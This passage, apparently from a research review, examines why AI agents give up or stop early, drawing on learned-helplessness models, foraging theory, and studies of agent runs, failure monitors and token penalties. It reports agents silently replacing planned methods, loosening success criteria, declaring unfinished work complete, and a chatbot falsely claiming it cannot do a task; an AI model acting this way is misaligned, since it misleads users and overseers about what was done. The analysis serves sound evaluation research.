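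An agent with no experience might start from Beta(1,1), which treats every chance of success as equally likely. As it fails, its estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, so it quits after four failures. An agent that starts from Beta(8,2) has the beliefs the first agent would have after seven successes and one failure, and it quits only after 31 failures. Early success makes an agent slower to give up, as it did for the dogs that learned to escape first.

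Once an agent quits, it gets no new evidence about whether trying works, so its estimate stays low even if the task becomes easy. This self-sustaining fall in effort is motivational collapse.

Bad luck alone can make an agent quit. If the true chance of success is 30%, each try is worth 1 on average, and an agent that can repeat the task indefinitely should never stop. But an agent that starts with a Beta(1,1) prior has a 24% chance of failing its first four tries and about a 40% chance of quitting eventually. Starting with a more optimistic Beta(8,2) prior reduces the chance of quitting to less than 0.1%, but the agent then puts 62 units of effort into an impossible task before it quits, instead of 8.

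An agent that values what it could learn from a try is less likely to collapse. After four failures, the next try on its own is worth $10/6 - 2 = -0.33$. But it has a 1/6 chance of succeeding, which would raise the estimate to 2/7 and make each later try worth 0.86. With time for three more tries after this one, the chance to use that knowledge adds $\frac{1}{6} \times 3 \times 0.86 = 0.43$, so the agent should carry on. With time for only two, it adds 0.29, and the agent should quit. An agent that looks ahead can still give up on a worthwhile task, but it generally takes more failures.

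Information is worth much less to an agent that is sure of its low estimate. Beta(100,500) has the same average as Beta(1,5), the belief of the agent that has just quit. One success would get the Beta(1,5) agent trying again, but it would raise the Beta(100,500) agent's estimate only from 16.7% to 16.8%, and that agent would need 25 successes in a row before it thought another try worthwhile. The Beta(100,500) agent more closely resembles the helpless dogs, which sometimes escaped and then went back to enduring the shock.

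The toy model tracks how often trying succeeds, which differs slightly from control. *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* gives three reasons someone might stop exploring: they can't control what happens, the average reward for exploring is low, or exploring is rarely rewarded at all. In Hew and Bramley's *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026), people tried to influence changing variables in real time. Low practical control reliably produced helpless behaviour, however common rewards were. To reproduce this, the toy agent would also have to track how often success comes without trying, and act only if trying improved its chances enough to justify the effort.

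### Yoked copies of a language model

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) adapted the yoked design to language models. Two copies of a model can start with identical weights, whereas two dogs always differ. The experiments measured how quickly the copies later learned a new task, not whether they gave up.

In the first experiment, copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, played a text game by answering A or B twice. One copy in each pair earned a reward 90% of the time when it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Either copy also lost 0.2 for answering B first, which represented the effort of pressing a panel. Training adjusted the weights after every eight games, 64 times in all.

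Over eight pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games. The yoked copies gave it in 634 games, and in 2,369 they answered A twice, which cost nothing. The yoked copies were right to avoid a cost that gained them nothing, though their behavior looks a little like giving up.

Schulz then kept only the weights and trained each copy on a version of the game with new answer symbols, using each of the four possible sequences as the target in turn. The copies with control improved by an average of 4.0 percentage points more than their twins and did better in all eight pairs. On two of the targets they started behind but were well ahead after four updates. After 16 updates both copies performed equally well, so control had affected how fast they learned but not the final result.

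The advantage also appeared with eight newly trained starting models and with a model about three times as large. But in the new starting models, the advantage was small and uncertain when the target was the reverse of the previously rewarded sequence.

To find out whether control had helped one copy or the lack of it had harmed the other, Schulz trained reference copies that did no reward learning in the game and only repeated an exercise that all the copies shared. The copies with control later improved 3.8 points more than the reference copies. The yoked copies, which lacked control, improved 0.6 points more than the reference copies, though the margin of error includes a disadvantage of up to 0.2 points. Control therefore helped later learning much more than its absence harmed it.

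The experiment found a benefit of control, which fits the revised theory's emphasis on what an animal learns from having control. But it did not reproduce helplessness, because the yoked copies did about as well as copies that had received no rewards, whereas the yoked dogs did far worse than dogs that had received no shocks.

Some of the benefit may have come from practice, since the copies with control gave the same answers repeatedly. When Schulz trained other copies on those answers without the rewards, they improved 3.4 points more than the reference copies, which is most of the advantage.

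The second experiment removed this difference. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers, which Schulz had fixed in advance, and received two rewards in every set of eight games. The rewards always followed B and then A for one copy, but fell on random games for the other. No answer had a cost. The new task needed three answers in a row, with three options for each. Over the first eight updates, the copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved 8.7 points more, and they did better in all 16 pairs. Neither copy had chosen its answers, so control here means only that the rewards depended on those answers.

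Schulz also examined why the copies with control learned faster in the first experiment. A simplified model of each copy, built from its weights before the new task began, correctly predicted this advantage. The prediction depended on how far each training step would move the copy's answers, and hardly at all on its initial answers.

Random rewards push a model in inconsistent directions, so any consistent training might produce the same benefit, as Schulz notes. The experiments also used small models and artificial games. They are mainly relevant to training, because an unreliable grader could leave a model slower to learn from later corrections if the effect holds in large models. They provide little evidence about why an agent stops during a run, when its weights do not change.

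### Simulated learners that stop acting

Hu (2026), in *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, trained small neural networks to choose actions when they met threats, prey or possible allies. When threats were very strong, agents that valued dominance and protection showed helplessness at an average rate of 15.2%. These agents showed no helplessness when threats were weaker. Agents that valued supporting others never showed helplessness, and no agents showed apathy.

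Hu built in both helplessness and apathy as actions. An agent chooses helplessness when it predicts that everything else will turn out too badly, and apathy when it predicts that nothing else will bring enough reward. Stronger threats make actions turn out worse, so we would expect more helplessness, and Hu did not make prey or allies rarer. The experiment also did not vary whether agents could control the threats while keeping the threats the same, so what Hu calls helplessness may just be caution.

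Agents in the same harsh conditions differed widely. Of 1,000 runs, 704 fell into a group averaging 20% helplessness and 296 into a group averaging 0.4%. Hu attributes this to chance differences in the order of early events, which can also decide whether the toy agent collapses.

Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives better evidence that avoidance can sustain itself. Agents learned to move around a grid towards a goal, and in one version a shock on the short route taught them to take a long detour. The avoidance continued after Prasad removed the penalties that had caused it, and the agents recovered only when training gradually exposed them to the threat. By contrast, agents that had learned to keep returning to a checkpoint for a bonus went back to normal once the bonus was gone.

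The likely reason, as in the toy model, is that an agent that avoids a place never learns that the danger there has gone. But these agents still reached their goals by the longer route, so they had lost one option but not their general motivation.

Prasad also got agents with no history of failure to stop moving forward entirely, by penalizing each forward step. As the penalty rose, the share of actions that moved them forward fell from 81% with no penalty to 73%, then 71%, then zero. An evaluator who saw only that an agent had stopped could not tell whether it had learned to expect failure or was avoiding the penalty.

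### Claims about working agents

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a research system, Agon, in which language-model agents act as scientist, programmer and auditor. It has run projects in more than ten fields. One of the faults its developers classify as "motivation failures" is what they call learned helplessness. The system stopped and said it was waiting for a human decision, although it had all the information it needed to continue. This wasted a whole night of computing time. Sun and colleagues believe earlier failures had led the system to treat further action as futile.

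The toy agent behaves this way after its fourth failure. But diagnosing helplessness requires evidence about the cause as well as a resemblance, and Sun and colleagues give no counts and no comparison with agents that had not failed. Agon's design also offers a simpler explanation, because it has the system ask the user for help when an agent repeatedly fails or when it faces a major scientific decision. A system that applied this rule too readily would stop after failures even if it did not expect further work to be useless.

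The other motivation failures fit helplessness less well. Agon sometimes abandoned an idea after one negative result, which is very little experience for learning that effort is useless. Sun and colleagues suggest that Agon did not know how often a first experiment fails because of a bug. If so, telling it to check for bugs before giving up might help.

In another case, an agent kept improvising ways to get a model running without reading the manual that explained how. When a human ordered it to read the manual, it succeeded immediately. A helpless agent would have stopped trying, but this one persisted with the wrong approach. Another experiment failed 13 times before it produced valid data, according to an appendix that Agon itself wrote, so repeated failure does not always stop the system.

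Sun and colleagues describe a system that, after several failures, declared a project ready to write up while key experiments were unfinished. They call this premature convergence on writing, and it is the most plausible case of disguised giving up. They interpret it as the system not wanting to continue, but the system may have misjudged what counts as finished.

A yoked comparison could help separate these explanations. Two copies of an agent would fail the same number of times before starting the same new task. One copy's actions would affect whether it failed, while the other would fail regardless of what it did. If the agents learn helplessness, the copy without control should give up sooner on the new task.

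Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, draws a looser analogy to helplessness. In a single 86-turn conversation, a chatbot readily analysed other companies but repeatedly declined to analyse its own provider, saying that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents. Lee calls this learned incapacity, meaning that training has made the model withhold answers it could give, but does not claim to have found the cause.

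Lee also describes the pattern with an equation:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A-C)}}$$

where $A$ is the pressure from safety rules and company policy, $C$ is the model's competence at the task, and $\beta$ is how sharply refusal responds to the gap between them. Because Lee infers both $A$ and $C$ from the conversation, the equation restates the pattern and does not explain it.

Another important flaw in the analogy is that a yoked dog can't affect the shock, while a chatbot trained to avoid a subject can affect its reward by avoiding it. The chatbot has learned to avoid answers that earn low rewards. An evaluator could still mistake its false claims of inability for a real limit on what the model can do.

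### Repetition and shortcuts after failure

Failure can also change an agent's behaviour without making it passive. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small language models were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. In both test environments, the record of the failure made every model more likely to repeat the call, because it included the text of that call. This happened even though the models could read the error message. Telling them not to repeat themselves did not solve the problem, but a harness that changed the context after a failure without showing them the failed call did help.

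Agents may also be unable to find another way to do a task. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), tools stopped working and the error message included an explicit instruction to try a different one, but agents often failed to find an alternative that worked. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones did much better than smaller ones, which suggests the failures were due more to limited ability than to low motivation. These models are old, so current ones may recover more easily.

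Some agents respond to failure by taking shortcuts. When Agon's programmer agent met an obstacle, it tended to replace the planned method with a simpler one without telling the scientist agent. When an algorithm kept failing, the system sometimes loosened its definition of success, and in one case it eventually accepted a tracking error of five metres. In both kinds of shortcut, the system did less than the task required while appearing busy, though Sun and colleagues do not class either as a motivation failure.

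These cases do not show whether the failures caused the shortcuts, since a hard task would produce more of both. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, could test this more directly by giving a model the same problem with and without a record of earlier failures and looking for a difference in its internal activity. They could then suppress that difference while leaving the record in place. If the model went back to the planned method, that would be good evidence that its response to failure had caused the shortcut.

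## When giving up is the right decision

Quitting after four failures is right if the task is impossible, but a mistake if the next attempt had a good chance of working. To judge whether an agent stopped too early, an evaluator needs a standard for when it should have stopped. Biologists have such a standard for foraging animals, and psychologists have used it to measure effort costs in people, but it needs some changes before it fits AI agents.

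### When a forager should leave

The ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem in 1976. It concerns an animal feeding in a patch, such as a bush, where food gets harder to find the longer it stays. The animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate available in the environment. *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* explains that this average must include the time spent travelling between patches.

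Suppose that $t$ minutes in an orchard yield $g(t)$ apples, and walking to the next orchard takes $T$ minutes. The average rate is $g(t)/(t+T)$, and it is highest when

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t+T}$$

where $g'(t)$ is the current rate of picking. If $g(t) = 10\sqrt{t}$ and the walk takes four minutes, the best stay is also four minutes. The picker then has 20 apples for every eight minutes, or 2.5 a minute, and the rate of picking has just fallen to 2.5. There are still apples on the trees, but staying for them would lower the average. If the walk takes nine minutes, the picker should stay for nine and leave at about 1.7 apples a minute.

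Suppose that the four-minute walk is also tiring, and the picker would give up 4.5 apples to avoid the effort. Subtracting 4.5 from $g(t)$ makes the best length of stay 6.25 minutes, by which time the rate of picking has fallen to 2 apples a minute. A researcher who sees someone leave at 2 apples a minute instead of 2.5 can therefore calculate the effort cost without asking about it.

In *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort*, Bustamante, Barch and colleagues (2024) used this method with 52 people diagnosed with major depression and 27 people with no psychiatric diagnosis. Participants picked apples in virtual orchards, where each harvest was about 12% smaller than the one before. The journey between orchards always took the same time, but in some blocks it required a harder memory task or faster key presses with the little finger. The longer someone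 put off leaving when the journey was hard, the higher their effort cost. Nobody had to accept or refuse an offer of work, so the researchers hoped participants would be less inclined to work hard just to please them.

Effort costs did not differ between the two groups, which adds to the disagreement among studies of depression. Among the depressed participants, those with more anhedonia or behavioural apathy had higher costs for physical effort, while those with more anxiety had lower costs for mental effort. The more severely depressed participants also stayed longer in each orchard when the journey was easy. Expecting little reward from other orchards would produce this, since it gives a person little reason to leave.

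Wolpe, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour*, found the opposite relationship in an online task with 350 young and older adults. People with more depressive symptoms stayed for less time, which generally brought them closer to the best strategy, because people usually leave too late in these tasks. The best stays lasted between about 2 and 7.5 seconds, and participants stayed 1.6 to 2.6 seconds too long on average.

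Part of the error may come from applying a standard that assumes too much. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, notes that the model's forager is completely informed and learns nothing as it feeds. A person who is unsure what the next patch holds may have good reason to stay. People and rats also vary in when they leave, even in similar conditions, and *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* finds that a partly random decision fits this variation better than a fixed leaving point does. A single early departure by a forager, or a single early stop by an agent, is therefore weak evidence that its standard is wrong.

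In the orchard task, leaving takes effort, so a high effort cost makes people stay. For an AI agent, continuing takes effort and stopping takes none, so a high effort cost should make it leave early. Apples also arrive steadily but in shrinking numbers, while an agent's best score may not move for hours and then jump.

### What agents had done just before they stopped

*Long-Horizon Scaling* has the best evidence on whether agents stop at sensible moments. It covers 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and 1,517 runs of nine models on FrontierSWE, a public set of 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Agents ended 66% of the AutoLab runs themselves, and 77% of the FrontierSWE runs ended before the limit, typically about halfway through. The FrontierSWE records don't give the reason, but nearly all of these runs ended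 shortly after the agent submitted work for grading.

Both benchmarks grade work while the agent is still running and keep the best score, so the researchers could see how each run was progressing when it ended. For the detailed analyses, they used the 724 FrontierSWE runs with complete grades. They compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. This holds task difficulty and model ability constant, unlike a simple comparison of long and short runs.

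Agents tended to stop after submitting something, whether or not it was better than what they already had. Runs that had improved more recently were more likely to stop than runs that had gone longer without improving, the opposite of what we would expect if agents quit because they were getting nowhere. But the improvement wasn't the cause, because it no longer predicted stopping once the researchers allowed for the time since the agent's last submission, while recent submission still did. The last submission before an early ending was a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for earlier submissions in the same runs.

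The agents' final messages fit this. On AutoLab, 87% of them claimed the work was complete, and only 3% mentioned time. Agents checked the clock in only about one run in ten, so most had no measurement of how much budget was left.

About 11% of the AutoLab stops were not decisions to stop. In these cases, the agent announced its next step but ended its turn before taking it, wrote a tool call as ordinary text so the harness did not run it, or waited for approval when no user was present. A theory of motivation does not need to explain these stops, so evaluators should remove them before fitting one.

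### What the unused time was worth

To estimate how many points were lost by stopping, the researchers compared each stopped run with runs of the same model on the same task that were still going and were within 5 points of it when it stopped. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Stricter matching on AutoLab, which in some versions also required similar recent progress, gave gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points.

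These figures are probably the best available estimate, but they could be too high. An agent may stop because it has run out of ideas, while the agent it is matched with continues because it still has one, even though their scores are equal. Making the stopped agents continue would show whether the figures are too high, but nobody did this.

The researchers also calculated how scores would have changed if the harness had started a fresh run whenever an agent quit, using the recorded runs as the fresh attempts. Keeping the best result from all attempts raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The fresh attempts used about a quarter and a fifth of a task's time budget, respectively, all of which the first agent had left unused. GPT-5.5, which typically stopped after 21% of its budget on AutoLab, gained 13.4 points. The unused time could therefore have raised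 scores, but the gain does not show that the original run would have improved if it had continued, because a fresh attempt may succeed by taking a different approach.

Restarting helps only at the right moment. When the harness also restarted any run that had gone a fifth of its budget without improving, it scored 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 lower on FrontierSWE than when it restarted only agents that had quit. A rule modelled on the marginal value theorem switched to a fresh run when recent gains fell below those expected from a new run. It scored below the best simple strategies that used the same amount of time. Unlike an unproductive orchard, which will stay that way, a stalled agent may be about to make a large improvement, and a restart throws away the work that would have led to it.

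### A rule for continuing

To see which stalled runs deserve more time, the researchers looked separately at how likely a run was to improve and how large the improvement would be. The longer a run had gone without a new best score, the less likely it was to reach one in the next step. This decline was clear on FrontierSWE but only slight on AutoLab. When a run did improve, the time since its last best score had no detectable effect on the size of the improvement.

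The size of a jump depended on headroom, the distance between a run's best score so far and a score known to be reachable, which the researchers set at the 75th percentile of other models' final results. A run 10 points behind another run of the same model made jumps that were 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. For example, two GLM-5.2 runs had each gone about a tenth of their budget without improving. The run at 91 points gained 1 more point before it ended, while the run at 65 gained 22.7.

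The resulting rule is to continue while

$$\pi\,\mu(g) > c$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of a new best score in the next step, $\mu(g)$ is the improvement to expect if one comes, given headroom $g$, and $c$ is the cost of the step in points. Suppose the chance is 0.1 and the cost is 1. If the expected improvement is 20 points, another step is worth 2 on average, so the agent should continue. If the expected improvement is 2, the step is worth 0.2 and the agent should stop. The break-even point is an improvement of 10.

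A dry spell lowers $\pi$, the chance of improving. If it falls from 0.1 just after an improvement to 0.05 after a long wait, the expected improvement has to exceed 20 before the next step is worth taking on its own. An agent that expects 25 should still continue, while one that expects 5 should stop however recently it improved. At 15, the next step isn't worth taking on its own, but a success would raise the chance again and might make later steps worthwhile, so the simple rule isn't enough to decide. The researchers proved that a dry spell can change the right decision only in this uncertain middle range, as long as the chance of improving never rises during a dry spell or as the run goes on, and expected improvements never shrink as headroom grows. On the recorded runs, taking the dry spell into account left the decision for the next step unchanged 80% of the time on AutoLab and 72% on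 FrontierSWE.

They then tested a controller that restarted agents that quit and ended runs when the expected gain per unit of time, estimated from headroom and elapsed time, fell too low. It used half the task budget on average and beat the best simple strategies by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. Its gains were only 2.6 and 1.2 points when it used the time since the last improvement instead of headroom. The controller needs earlier results from other models to estimate what score is reachable, and these don't exist for a new research question.

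The value of $c$ matters as much as headroom, and whoever pays for the run determines it. On a benchmark where unused time is worth nothing, $c$ is close to zero and almost any chance of improvement justifies continuing, but a customer who pays for every token may prefer an agent that stops early. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both typically stopped after about a fifth of their AutoLab budgets. They ranked last of the seven models in points gained per hour allowed, but per hour worked, Gemini ranked first and GPT-5.5 second. Early hours are more productive for every model, which raises the hourly average of models that stop early. But even between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs were still going, Gemini ranked first and GPT-5.5 third.

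In this rule, an agent with an effort cost of its own would behave as if $c$ were higher than the value its user had set. If it acted as if $c$ were 3, it would give up even when the next step was worth 2. It would still stop mostly in runs with little left to gain, but the recorded agents did not show this pattern. Once the researchers had allowed for the timing of submissions, a run's current score made no detectable difference to whether it stopped, compared with other runs at the same point in the same task.

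This counts against the idea that agents were weighing effort against the gains actually available. But an agent usually can't see what other runs have scored, so it could be weighing effort against a bad guess about those gains. One result also suggests that agents settle for a score that is good enough. On FrontierSWE, agents were 7.2 percentage points more likely to stop in the next step after a submission passed the median final score of other models. Passing the 75th percentile had no clear effect, and neither did passing the median on AutoLab.

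### Working on when failure is likely

Agents also make the mistake of working for too long. On AutoLab, the headroom controller helped DeepSeek V4 Pro more than any other model, improving its score by 14.2 points at half the budget. DeepSeek typically used 95% of its allotted time, much of it after it had stopped making useful progress.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a run is going to fail. Five models worked on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching, software faults and a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run, then replayed it to the same model one turn at a time and asked how much more budget the model would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. In every combination of model and task, models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated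 it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

Their judgements were still good enough to be useful. Ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it wrongly declared success impossible in 6.6% of checks on runs that went on to succeed, compared with 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. The original runs continued past these points because nobody had asked the model for its opinion. Like the agents that admitted skipping work when a user questioned them, a model may be able to make a judgement that it doesn't use while working.

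A separate monitor can make the judgement instead. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on excerpts from programming runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually passed. At the fifth tool step and every third step after that, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results, and ends the run if the failure score is too high. The researchers tested it on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and part of the costlier SWE-bench Pro.

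| Tasks and agent | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

Monitoring pays for itself only if the share of spending it avoids exceeds the cost of the monitor, as a share of original spending, plus the share of successes it loses. If $s$ is the share avoided, $m$ the cost of monitoring and $r$ the share of successes lost, the cost per solved task changes by a factor of

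$$\frac{1-s+m}{1-r}$$

As the monitor for Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, Claude Opus 5 spotted failures better than the small models did. It avoided 16.0% of the spending and lost 4.3% of the successes, but its checks cost 44.9% of the original spending, so each solved task became about 35% more expensive.

Cost per solved task can also make a harsh policy look good. In the third row of the table, the monitor cut total spending by about 45% but also stopped 28% of the repairs that would have worked. That is a good trade for someone with an endless supply of equally useful tasks, who can spend the savings on the next one, just as a forager can move to the next orchard. Someone who needs one particular fault repaired can't make up for losing that repair by moving to another task.

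Failure is sometimes predictable almost from the beginning. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes, simple statistical classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict when three small models would fail at a crafting game and a simulated online shop. In the best case, after one round of interaction, the probe gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one 86% of the time. In the shop, predictions for one model were close to chance until after the second round.

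The researchers placed a check at each of the first six rounds. A successful run has to pass all of them, so two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs can together pass as few as 96%. The researchers therefore set the checks jointly to keep a chosen share of successful runs. When the target was 90%, the system saved 60.2% of all generated tokens in the best combination of model and task and 24.7% in the worst. When it was 95%, the savings in the same two combinations were 45.0% and 13.6%. Probes also did better than a monitor that used only simple features of the agent's visible behaviour. The tasks were short, at most 20 rounds, and the models were small, so it isn't clear how well these results would apply to an agent that works for days.

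A run that is predicted to fail may still be recoverable. Liang and colleagues note that their labels record only what happened when the agent continued unchanged, and that the run might have recovered if it had continued differently. If agents often fail on some kind of task because they don't try hard enough, a monitor trained on those failures will learn to end such runs, and the resources saved will make those decisions look correct. Before ending a run, an evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do should try a restart, a hint or an instruction to continue.

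### Which stops look rational

Some early stops meet the standard. AutoLab runs that had passed the 75th percentile of other models' scores gained only 0.8 points on average over the next tenth of the budget, so stopping there usually lost little. Agents also seem partly able to tell when they have reached this point. When they claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns, another run of the same model later overtook them 24% of the time, compared with 46% for other claims of completion. The research agent that stopped seven hours before its deadline may also have met the standard, since Kirgis and colleagues doubted that more time would have helped it.

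Unless time has a high cost, an agent does not meet the standard if it stops right after a submission that changed nothing, with most of its budget left and a much higher score within reach. The *SkillHorizon* agent that quit after publishing 11 of its 81 pages is the clearest failure, because it could have made more progress without a lucky breakthrough. Only a very high cost per step would justify stopping there, so an effort cost remains a possible explanation of that case.

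Effort cost is a less convincing explanation of why agents in general stop when they do. An agent that disliked effort should abandon hopeless work first, yet agents often continue runs that are going to fail and stop runs that could still improve. The evidence for these two mistakes comes partly from different models and tasks. Still, both could result from a habit of quitting once there is a presentable draft to hand in and otherwise continuing until the budget runs out. An effort-cost model would be useful only if it predicted when agents stop better than assuming this habit does.

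## What could act as an effort cost in a language model

A language model does not tire during a run, because its weights stay fixed however many tool calls it makes. If an effort cost makes agents stop early, that cost must come from something other than fatigue. The candidates are length penalties in training, training mostly on short tasks, settings that control reasoning, instructions to be brief, and context limits. Some of these could make an agent weigh work against reward, while others would only give it a habit of stopping.

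### A price on tokens

Models often write more and more as reinforcement learning goes on. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a term for length to the reward. In the simplest version,

$$\text{reward} = S - \lambda n$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is the price of each. This is the linear effort cost from the studies of people, with tokens in place of force.

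Let $p(n)$ be the chance that the work would pass if the agent handed it in after $n$ tokens. Writing $\Delta n$ more tokens raises the expected reward only if

$$p(n+\Delta n) - p(n) > \lambda\,\Delta n$$

With $\lambda$ at one millionth, another 50,000 tokens have an effort cost of 0.05, so they must add more than 5 percentage points to the chance of success to be worthwhile. The agent has to consider all the remaining work, because progress can come in jumps. If a task needs 200,000 more tokens and the chance of success stays at zero until the end, then rises to 60%, finishing is worth $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so the agent should carry on even though the first 50,000 tokens don't raise the chance of success.

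The same price can have little effect on short tasks and a large one on long tasks. Suppose $p(n) = 1 - e^{-n/m}$, where a larger $m$ means a longer task. The best place to stop is where the slope of this curve equals $\lambda$:

$$n^* = m \ln\frac{1}{\lambda m}$$

If $m$ is 100,000, the best policy writes about 230,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. If $m$ is 500,000, it writes about 347,000 and succeeds half the time. If $m$ is a million, it does not start. *SkillHorizon* found a similar pattern, with extreme early stops becoming much more common as the workload grew.

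Some developers charge for length only when an attempt succeeds. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a reward of $1 - \gamma n$ for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, where $\gamma$ is the price per token. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives a successful run the reward

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,\max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

so the first $N$ tokens are free and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty after that. Going from $N$ to $2N$ tokens costs as much as going from $2N$ to $4N$, so each further token gets cheaper as the run goes on. Fatigue in people has the opposite effect.

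Penalizing tokens only in successful runs changes when stopping maximizes expected reward. The expected reward after $n$ tokens is $p(n)(1-\gamma n)$, where $p(n)$ is the chance of passing and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. Suppose $\gamma$ is one millionth and an agent has written 100,000 tokens. If its work has an 80% chance of passing, writing another 50,000 tokens raises the expected reward only if it adds more than about 4.7 percentage points to that chance. At a 10% chance, the threshold is about 0.6 points. At zero, any increase is enough, because failed runs receive no penalty regardless of length.

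A model trained this way should stop once it has something that will probably pass, and persist when the work is going badly. Recorded agents roughly follow this pattern, so they could have learned an effort cost from a penalty on successes alone, even though they continue hopeless runs. This evidence is only suggestive, because we don't know whether developers trained those agents with such a penalty.

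Some developers have publicly described the token penalties used to train their models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) documents a token penalty in reinforcement learning that is stronger at lower effort settings. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection describes penalising tokens beyond a budget that depends on the effort level. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on difficult problems, and its model learns this difference. Developers sometimes reward length instead. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents for long searches and gives them a limited bonus for tool calls when the answer earns at least some credit, because rewarding the answer alone gave agents little reason to keep exploring.

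The penalty is an inference for the Claude and GPT models whose early stops are best documented. Yoshua Bengio tells Nolan that developers train models to avoid using too much computing power, for economic reasons. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, adds that human graders used to favour long answers, and that developers who overcorrect get models that do less than users ask. Neither describes how a particular model learned to stop. But a penalty suited to short training tasks could make a model stop too early on a project lasting days, where further progress is slow and a grader might not notice it.

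### A cost or a habit

A length penalty is applied only during training, so it can affect a deployed agent only through the weights that training produced. The agent could have learned to estimate the benefit of more work and compare it with an effort cost. It could also have learned to stop at certain cues, such as a passing test or a long transcript, because stopping there earned more reward in training.

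An agent that weighs effort as a cost should be willing to work harder when success is worth more. Suppose using another 50,000 tokens has an effort cost of 0.05 and raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points. If success is worth 1, the extra work is worth 0.03 and the agent should stop. If success is worth 2, the extra work is worth 0.06 and the agent should continue. An agent that stops out of habit would stop in both cases. The penalties described above mostly start from a reward of 1 for success, whatever the task is worth, so they give a model no practice in working harder when more is at stake.

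Training on short runs can teach a model to give up early, even without any penalty. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained on runs of different lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K model gave up too soon, the 12K model persisted productively, and the 16K model often kept going too long. On one text-editing task, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of work, while the 16K model succeeded in three and averaged 23. On another task, the 16K model often wrote a working script, noticed a trivial formatting fault, and broke the script while trying to fix it.

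The study included only eight attempts per task, but it found the same tendency to continue across its tasks. Continuing helped where the agent had to recover from a setback and hurt where shorter training was already enough. An agent weighing costs and benefits would have continued mainly where doing so helped.

In some models, the limit on effort falls between a cost the model weighs and a fixed habit. *e1* (2025) trained a model with an effort number in the prompt. Changing the number changed how much the model wrote when the length penalty was large, but had no effect when the penalty was a tenth as large. After training on mathematics alone, the effort setting also affected length and accuracy in other subjects. A model can therefore learn to respond to a stated cost of tokens, but it might still ignore a task's importance if the prompt doesn't express it in the form the model learned.

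### What effort settings change

Many models now let users choose a reasoning-effort level, from "low" or "none" up to "max". If raising the level lowered an effort cost, the model should do more work mainly where more work might help.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on mathematics, science, terminal and software tasks, changing only the effort setting. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4. The researchers conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget that the agent adjusts to the task's difficulty.

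An agent cannot be sure that it has solved a task, so some of the extra work may have been sensible checking. But in the terminal tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks between the lowest and highest levels rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. This looks more like a stronger habit of checking than a reduction in a cost that the agent weighs against likely gains.

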